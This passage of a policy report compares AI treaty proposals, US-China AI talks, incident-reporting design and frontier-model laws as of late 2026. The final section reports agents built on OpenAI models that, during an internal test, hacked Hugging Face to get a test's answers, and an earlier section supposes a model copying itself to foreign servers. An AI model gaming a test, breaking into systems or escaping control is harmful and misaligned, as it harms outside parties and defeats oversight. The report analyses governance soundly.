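The AP-NORC question probably overstates public support for a treaty, since people lose nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Under MIRI's treaty, Americans would have to accept Chinese inspectors, possibly decades without new frontier models and, as a last resort, military strikes. A person could consistently say that AI is developing too fast and oppose all of these terms.

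A better test would describe a specific treaty and let people hear the case against it. The University of Maryland did this in August 2025 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that it could give an advantage to enemies who kept using such weapons. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, with no significant difference between the parties.

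This is the most encouraging poll for supporters of an AGI treaty, because support persisted after a direct appeal to fear of rivals. But it concerned only one class of weapon, and few people would lose a job or savings if the world banned it. A limit on general-purpose AI would affect products that millions of people use and companies in which many have invested. Its opponents would also have months and large budgets to make their case, which a pollster's script cannot reproduce.

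Americans who see China as a rival may still support international bodies. In a survey reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important and Chinese dominance very unfavourably, yet they preferred multinational and public-private forms of governance. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, likewise reports that international scientific organisations were among people's top choices to decide on its development. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents had no such preference. One possible reason for the difference is that some people take "multinational" to mean a group of allies, as in Forethought's plan, while others imagine an organisation in which China has a vote.

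### A popular bill that has not become law

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that 68% of voters supported the bill. In late October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

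The bill has not become law, and by November Casar was calling a narrower measure a priority for the next Congress. That measure would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

Support was 68% for this bill and 21% for an outright ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll, partly because respondents were offered different alternatives. Voters who support a ban when it is the only option may prefer mandatory standards, which legislators can usually offer. Definitions matter too. If the list of precursor traits covers current systems, as the Reason headline suggests, some voters who oppose superintelligence would have unknowingly supported outlawing a product they use.

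Politicians also have weak incentives to act. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither party. A voter who wants AI to slow down but trusts neither party has little reason to switch votes over it. Polls that ask only for an opinion cannot show whether AI matters more to that voter than prices or health care. Even if both houses passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

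A treaty would need two thirds of the Senate, so it would require support from both parties, but concern about AI has grown mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A senator from a conservative state may therefore feel no more pressure than three years ago.

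### Intelligence Rising

Role-play exercises can recreate some pressures that a questionnaire leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing for researchers, data and computing power to develop "radically transformative" AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. An expert in eliciting judgements then asked the three senior facilitators a structured set of questions about what they had seen, so the findings are patterns the facilitators recognised rather than a count of how the games ended.

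Cooperation was hard to achieve and usually came from the top down. Governments either nationalised their AI companies, which was easier for the Chinese team, or formed partnerships with them, which was easier for the American team. Companies often stressed safety to governments but gave it a low priority internally, so they rarely held back until a government stepped in.

This solution does not transfer easily to relations between countries, because the United States and China have no government above them. When teams did agree to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Players often stole model weights or research secrets. A treaty that relied on declarations alone would probably work badly with players like these, which supports the case for verification.

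Blocs usually formed along national lines, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. In these games, the leading side apparently carried on until its rival attacked, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage will keep states from rushing towards superintelligence. However, players do not have to live with the results of a war, so the games may exaggerate how willing leaders would be to risk one.

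Over the four years, the facilitators became more worried that a race could lead directly to a military conflict. They also came to see a guarantee of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. With such a guarantee in place, they were more willing to accept the idea of China winning the race. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong incentives to compete.

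Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules put teams in race-like conditions. Frequent racing in the game is therefore weak evidence that real governments will race. A designer who expected AI to spread slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues do, would write different rules and probably see different behaviour.

The players are another source of bias. People who volunteer several hours to a game about AI risk are likely to be unusually interested in the subject, and the facilitators noticed that players in later years arrived knowing more about it. Players also brought their own politics to the game. Elections in the game often disrupted long-term American plans, but American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. If players struggle to imitate the other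 party in their own country, their portrayals of foreign leaders deserve even more caution.

Still, the players' difficulty in cooperating is informative because they had probably heard the arguments about catastrophe and had no shareholders or voters to satisfy. Actual officials would be more tempted to cheat, but they would also have months to negotiate, professional diplomats, and intelligence services to check what the other side was doing.

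### How a treaty might fail inside China

The game treats the Chinese government as one team, and most of the formal models treat China as one player. In a policy exercise by Apart Research, an AI safety group, a participant looked at what might happen inside the country after it signed an agreement. The participant searched *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, for places where China's political system would undermine it. The proposal's first phase is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators, independent of political decision-making, would license smaller projects and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies.

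Chinese regulators are not independent of the Communist Party and answer to political priorities, so a regulator might overlook a small breach by a favoured company and then a larger one. China's civil nuclear industry offers a more realistic model than independent regulation. The Chinese agencies that oversee it are part of party-led ministries, but they have technical expertise and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty could therefore require competence and outside checks instead of independence.

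Local government is the next weak point. Officials in Chinese provinces advance their careers through growth and investment, and an AI company can bring both. When Beijing ordered a reduction in air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors to protect their industries. The cheating declined only after the central government sent its own inspectors. If local governments misreported data centres in a similar way, Beijing could unknowingly give its treaty partners false figures. Foreign governments might well mistake this for deliberate cheating.

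Companies could also evade the limits on their own. A laboratory might train several models that each stay below the compute threshold and then merge them into a more capable one. Weak internal oversight would make this easier to hide. The test's example is Pinduoduo, a Chinese retailer whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with competitors. American companies have an incentive to look for the same loopholes, but according to the test, Chinese companies face weaker liability and less predictable courts.

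Even if all these parts worked, China's interests could change. While it depends on foreign chips, it has a reason to keep a treaty that preserves its access to them, but that reason disappears once it can produce advanced chips in large numbers. *A Narrow Path* addresses the risk of a country defecting only in its second phase, after the treaty system is in place. The recommendation from the test is to offer members advanced chips, access to safe models and a share of the economic benefits from the beginning.

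A stress test of this kind can find a weakness, but it can't measure how likely that weakness is to cause a failure. One person chose the precedents, and someone who started with China's nuclear industry instead of its air-quality monitors could have reached a more hopeful conclusion. The United States would need a similar test that examined elections, lawsuits and corporate lobbying instead of provincial officials. The participant who examined China suspected that the American government and the leading AI companies might currently be the greater obstacle.

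## What governments have agreed to since 2023

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to sign texts about AI. A signature is a public commitment, so it is better evidence of what states will accept than a poll or a game. It can also mislead, since governments sign some texts mainly because they require nothing. The important details are which governments signed, which did not, whether the text is binding, and whether it specifies a test, a threshold or a way to check compliance.

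### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and called for safety testing and more openness from developers. The declaration is not binding, and it doesn't set a test that models have to pass or a level of capability at which anyone has to stop.

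Governments came closest to agreeing on a threshold for severe AI risk in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out when a frontier model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised to set risk thresholds for their own models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In 2026, the United Nations panel found that developers still chose their own thresholds.

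The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. About 60 governments and organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Because Britain objected partly to the statement's vagueness, the two refusals are poor evidence that both governments would reject a more precise agreement.

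In February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The commitments were voluntary and mostly concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. This allowed the United States to endorse them even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

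### A treaty with room for national security

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

Countries that sign the convention are bound by it only if they also ratify it, and only once it enters into force. That requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Biden administration signed for the United States but left ratification to successors with a very different view of AI regulation.

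The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closer than any of the summit texts to requiring a technical measure. Its parties have to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also have to require testing before anyone first uses a system, but each country decides when testing is appropriate. The parties report periodically to a conference of all the parties, but the convention has no compute threshold and no inspectors.

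The convention's exemptions matter for AGI. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems that are not yet available for use. If an intelligence agency trained a frontier model in a secret data centre, its government could ratify the convention and let the project continue, although other international law would still apply. Rivals would want to know about that project more than almost any other. The drafters got a binding text partly by leaving out what governments were least willing to expose, much as the test-ban negotiators left out underground explosions.

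### Geneva and Shanghai

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, both limited to non-military matters. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange views. The assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

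The panel published its preliminary report in July despite the American vote. The vote may still make the panel's work harder, because its experts depend on governments and companies for much of what they can learn about frontier models. The report is not binding, and its main value for a future treaty is that it identifies gaps, such as the lack of comparable evaluation standards, that negotiators could ask technical bodies to fill.

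The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the UN secretary-general called for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, a term for having AI write software from loose instructions without closely checking the result. Delegates could discuss rules but had no power to impose them.

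Ten days later, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The United States did not sign. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in the city that week. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier to spread access to AI and coordinate rules and technical standards, aims that many developing countries share. Its announced purposes did not include limiting compute or inspecting data centres, and states can join an organisation of this kind without having to restrict any AI model.

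Counting signatures can mislead, because the United States and China own so much of the compute. The UN panel's shares for 2025, 75% and 15%, give a rough range for how much frontier compute each group of signatories controls:

| Text | US | China | Share of compute | Binding | Test, threshold or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | At least 90% | No | A call for safety testing |
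| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Yes | No | 75–85% | No | A plan to define thresholds |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Signed | No | 75–85% | Once ratified and in force | Testing where appropriate, and periodic reports |
| Paris, 2025 | No | Yes | 15–25% | No | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | At least 90% | No | None required |
| Shanghai, 2026 | No | Yes | 15–25% | As a founding agreement | None among the announced purposes |

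Only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations included the countries with nearly all the AI compute, and neither required anything measurable. The Council of Europe convention would require more, but it does not include China, and the United States may never ratify it despite having signed. A treaty like MIRI's would need the New Delhi declaration's membership and far stricter obligations than the convention's, a combination no government has yet accepted.

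### Beijing and Washington

The United States and China have also negotiated with each other directly. Their first official dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after the two governments had recognised a need for formal talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi did agree that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

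The US-China talks then lapsed. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes the talks planned for September 2026 as the first official ones devoted solely to AI since President Trump returned to office about 20 months earlier. The gap suggests that a dialogue that depends on two leaders' interest can lapse when one of them is replaced.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not formally announced it, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it informally. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists considered the promise of the new channels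 uncertain.

The two governments also disagreed on what the rest of the summit meant. Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". It let both leaders announce a success, but people who have to decide whether to report an AI incident need to know what the terms mean.

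Bessent made a more specific proposal, an alert system for AI incidents, at a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. By the next day, Bessent was describing the hotline as agreed, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 24 September, as the summit in Washington began, Trump said he expected no new guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and saying that China wanted the same.

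Both governments then published their versions of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages side by side, and they differ in small ways:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
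| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical in substance, which is an improvement on May, but they differ on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", yet the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. An official reading the American version could take an "SI incident" to mean a failure of any AI system, or only one involving superintelligence in the older sense. A one-sentence definition could fix this, but neither text has one.

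The September session took place within US-China trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement helps because trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention. But a tariff dispute could interrupt discussions about AI safety, and either side might offer progress on AI in exchange for something unrelated. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, alongside other matters such as drug enforcement.

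### From testing practices to "minimum guardrails"

China's position differed somewhat from Trump's description. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. Wang did not propose any particular rule, and China may want a role in writing global standards for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Still, his call for new rules suggests that China does not want to leave AI exactly where it is.

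In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent added the testing of AI models to the agenda. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's published text. Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He also expected them to set up a direct line so that either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

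This was the first time in the 2026 talks that a senior American official publicly connected the talks to capability evaluations. Exchanging practices falls well short of agreeing on a shared test. For example, two laboratories can compare how they check whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen without agreeing on what score should block a release. They might also withhold their best methods, since a good test for dangerous abilities reveals what its designers know about producing those abilities. Bessent warned in the same speech that there should be "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

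Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition". These quotes come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's account of the interview, so they may not be exact. If they are accurate, Trump had moved in eight weeks from expecting no guardrails to approving of some. On the same day, he also said he opposed strong regulations that would control or suppress the technology and would not allow them, which is compatible with supporting guardrails that neither leader has defined.

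Bessent gave more detail about military AI after returning from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from one interview:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

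A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the others. "Involved" is also a weak standard. If a system proposed 200 targets an hour and one officer approved each one, the officer would have 18 seconds per target and could still count as involved. The understanding goes further than the one from 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but a rival would find it very hard to check because nobody watching a strike from outside can tell whether a person approved it.

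It is not publicly clear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen summit to advance it, and officials may have talked there without announcing a formal meeting. But Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), dated 24 November, after the summit, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Apparently no news outlet had reported a session by early December. The two presidents are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the trade truce are the main unfinished business, and neither government seems to have announced an agenda for AI.

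### What an incident channel would need

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. Suppose a Chinese company discovers at night that one of its models has copied itself to servers in several countries, including the United States. For the channel to work, someone in Beijing would have to recognise this as a reportable incident, decide to report it, and know whom to contact and what to reveal. The person who answered in Washington would have to know what to do next.

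Bessent's phrase about serious incidents involving a country's own models needs to be defined first. It could cover an escaped model, a criminal's use of a chatbot to attack a hospital, or alarming behaviour that a developer notices in a private test before release. It also leaves unclear which country a model belongs to. An American might download the weights of a Chinese model, modify it and run it on machines in a third country. If that model then causes a disaster, Beijing may not know about it, and Washington may not consider the model American.

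The channel also needs a trigger, meaning a level of seriousness and a deadline for reporting. A low bar would catch more real emergencies but bury them in false alarms. Suppose companies in one country record 1,000 unusual events a month, of which two are truly serious. The rates in this table are invented:

| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events reported | 90% of 2 = 1.8 | 50% of 2 = 1 |
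| Other events reported | 5% of 998 ≈ 50 | 0.1% of 998 ≈ 1 |
| Alerts per month | About 52 | About 2 |
| Share of alerts that are serious | About 3% | About 50% |

Officials would soon stop treating the alerts as urgent with the low bar, while the high bar would keep their attention but miss half of the dangerous events. Better tests would separate serious events from harmless ones more reliably, which is one reason Bessent's exchange of testing practices could help the channel.

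A deadline would also need a starting point. "Within 24 hours" could be counted from when an engineer first sees odd behaviour or from when a ministry confirms the cause, perhaps a week later.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not reveal who would staff the line. The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, but finance officials would need technical experts on call at any hour, and those experts would need quick access to the company concerned. Someone must also be willing to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, according to the Pentagon.

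Any alert reveals something to a rival, possibly including which model failed, what the model can do and which security flaw it exploited. The first message could give only the type of incident, the time, the systems at risk and whether engineers have contained the incident. Technical details could follow only if the other side needs them to protect itself. The governments could also promise not to use an alert as grounds for sanctions or share its contents with their own companies, but neither has published such a promise.

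The decision to report can be written as a simple condition. Let B be the value of the other side's help, D the cost of what the alert reveals, q the chance that the other side would find out anyway, and H the harm from being caught hiding the incident. Reporting is worth B − D and silence is worth −q × H, so a government gains by reporting when

B + q × H > D

If B is 0.5, H is 5 and D is 2, the government should report only if q is above 30%. If protecting the information halves D to 1, the threshold falls to 10%. Honest reporting therefore depends partly on monitoring, because a government that expects its rival to notice an escaped model has less to lose by admitting it. It also depends on how much the rival can learn from the admission.

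Finally, the two sides would need to agree on how to respond to an alert. The receiving country might acknowledge it within an hour, warn the operators of threatened networks and refrain from retaliating while the two sides exchange facts. Without such a plan, officials in Washington might read an alert about an escaped model as a confession, or as a cover story for a deliberate attack.

| Element | What was public by early December 2026 |
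|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Only Bessent's reference to serious incidents involving a country's models |
| Trigger and deadline | Bessent's word "promptly", with no threshold or time limit |
| Staff | No office or official named |
| Protection for shared information | Nothing |
| Agreed response | Nothing |

Chinese commentators noticed the same gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, asks what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share and what should happen to a country that fails to report. It cites a person close to the Chinese negotiating team, who explained that there had been very little time in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

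### Early steps or cheap gestures

The two governments may be building confidence by dealing with each other on small matters before they attempt larger ones. The agenda has grown at each summit, from a promise to talk in May to an incident channel in September and a principle for military AI in November. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. MIRI's plan for a treaty starts with modest promises and secure channels between officials.

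The other reading is that both leaders are making gestures that commit them to little while the competition goes on. Nothing they agreed in 2026 would stop either country from training any model it likes. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after it Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, and expected it to tighten its controls further. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

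A government would make the same announcements under either reading, so officials' later actions are better evidence. So far those actions slightly favour the sceptics, because the definitions and deadlines due in November have not appeared. But only about ten weeks have passed since the Washington summit, and governments have good reasons to keep some details of an emergency line secret. The chip restrictions are ambiguous evidence, because they show that competition continues but did not stop the presidents from meeting. The two countries may therefore be able to keep disputes over chips separate from talks about accidents.

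A working channel, like the other early steps in MIRI's plan, would be only weak evidence that the two countries would accept limits on AGI. But it could prevent a war by stopping officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. That danger would grow if states relied on threats of sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

A better sign of serious intent would be a step that is politically difficult. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would impose obligations on companies in both countries, and some of them would object. Negotiators would also have to start from existing rules, which differ on when a developer must test a model and whom it must tell about the results.

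## How different jurisdictions regulate the same model

Any agreement on what developers must do before a release would have to fit with rules companies already face. In late 2026 these rules come from the European Union, South Korea, China and two American states, and six companies also have a voluntary accord with the White House. The rules differ so much that a developer can have heavy duties for a model in one place and none for the same model in another.

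### Laws and promises in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the strictest requirements for frontier models. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it (including by having people try to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The code of practice mentioned earlier explains how to do this, and following it is one way to show compliance.

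These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, according to the law firm Cooley. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

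California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (McKay, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no standard for the framework and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

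Congress could override both state laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Overriding the state laws could therefore make American rules stronger or weaker, depending on what replaces them. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

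For now the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) calls the framework secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework, partly because outsiders cannot judge a confidential process.

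Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone. Trump called the accord morally binding. The companies have since promised to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

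South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and meet further criteria must assess and reduce risks and have a process for handling safety incidents. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

China has no law specifically for frontier models. Under rules from 2023, before a company offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a national standard, companies should test such services with at least 2,000 questions, many of them about political or discriminatory content. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, does discuss loss of control and help with weapons, but it is non-binding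 guidance.

| | EU | California | New York (from 2027) | South Korea | China | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models offered in the EU | Frontier models | Frontier models | Very large systems | Generative AI services for the mainland public | Signatories' frontier models |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties | 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500m revenue | Same for large developers | 10^26 FLOP plus other criteria | Influence on public opinion, not compute | None |
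| Evaluations | Required, including adversarial tests | Developer describes its own | Developer describes its own | Risk assessment | Security assessment before launch | Internal monitoring |
| Outside access | AI Office can demand access; code expects outside evaluators | None to the model | None to the model | Ministry can investigate | Regulator can test the service | Auditor hired by the company |
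| Reportable incident | Death, serious harm or major disruption | Four categories, mostly involving death or injury | Similar to California | Left to the developer's risk system | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | None defined |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None in the act | 1 to 4 hours | None |
| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general | Science ministry | Cyberspace Administration | None |
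| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | 30m won | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | None |

### A model that most of the rules miss

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $300 million trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in many countries. The model is at three times the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and carry out all the systemic-risk duties, unless it can show that the model does not pose such risks. If it ignored these duties, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. Since 3% of its turnover is $9 million, the limit would be €15 million, which is roughly $17 million, or nearly 6% of a year's revenue.

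The model was trained with less than a third of the compute that would trigger the frontier rules in California, New York and South Korea, so the company's revenue is not relevant there. The company also did not sign the White House Accord. China's filing rules would apply if the company offered a chatbot to the mainland public, but it could stay out of that market, as many foreign developers do.

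An American company would therefore have to test its model for the EU but not for any government in the United States. If the tests showed that the model helps amateurs make a pathogen, the AI Office could restrict it in Europe while Californians kept using it. The earlier hypothetical case of countries A and B is similar but has a different cause. Here, the EU and California both count later training as well as the initial run, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

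The higher threshold is also getting weaker as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that the MIRI drafters cite, the time t in years for 3 × 10^25 FLOP to achieve what once took 10^26 is given by

3 × 10^25 × 3^t = 10^26

t = ln(3.33) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.1

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, about 14 months before December 2026. If the estimate is right, the company's model could match one that would have barely been large enough for the law to cover when he signed it. Officials in California and the EU can propose or make changes to the definitions, but they have to keep doing so.

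If the same company trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, California's law would impose lighter requirements on it, including a short transparency report and the reporting of critical incidents. The law firm O'Melveny describes the civil penalties as applying to large frontier developers. On that reading, the company's $300 million in revenue would be too low for those penalties to apply if it broke these rules.

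A company with $600 million in revenue would instead have to write largely overlapping risk frameworks for the AI Office, California and, soon, New York. This duplication is expensive but manageable, since one long document could probably serve for all three. Direct conflicts are rarer, but one could arise if American agencies tested a model before release and classified their findings. The company might then know about a danger that it had to assess under EU law but could not discuss with the AI Office.

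### One incident and several clocks

These laws had an early test in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had carried out the attack during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a message board and 700 joined the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

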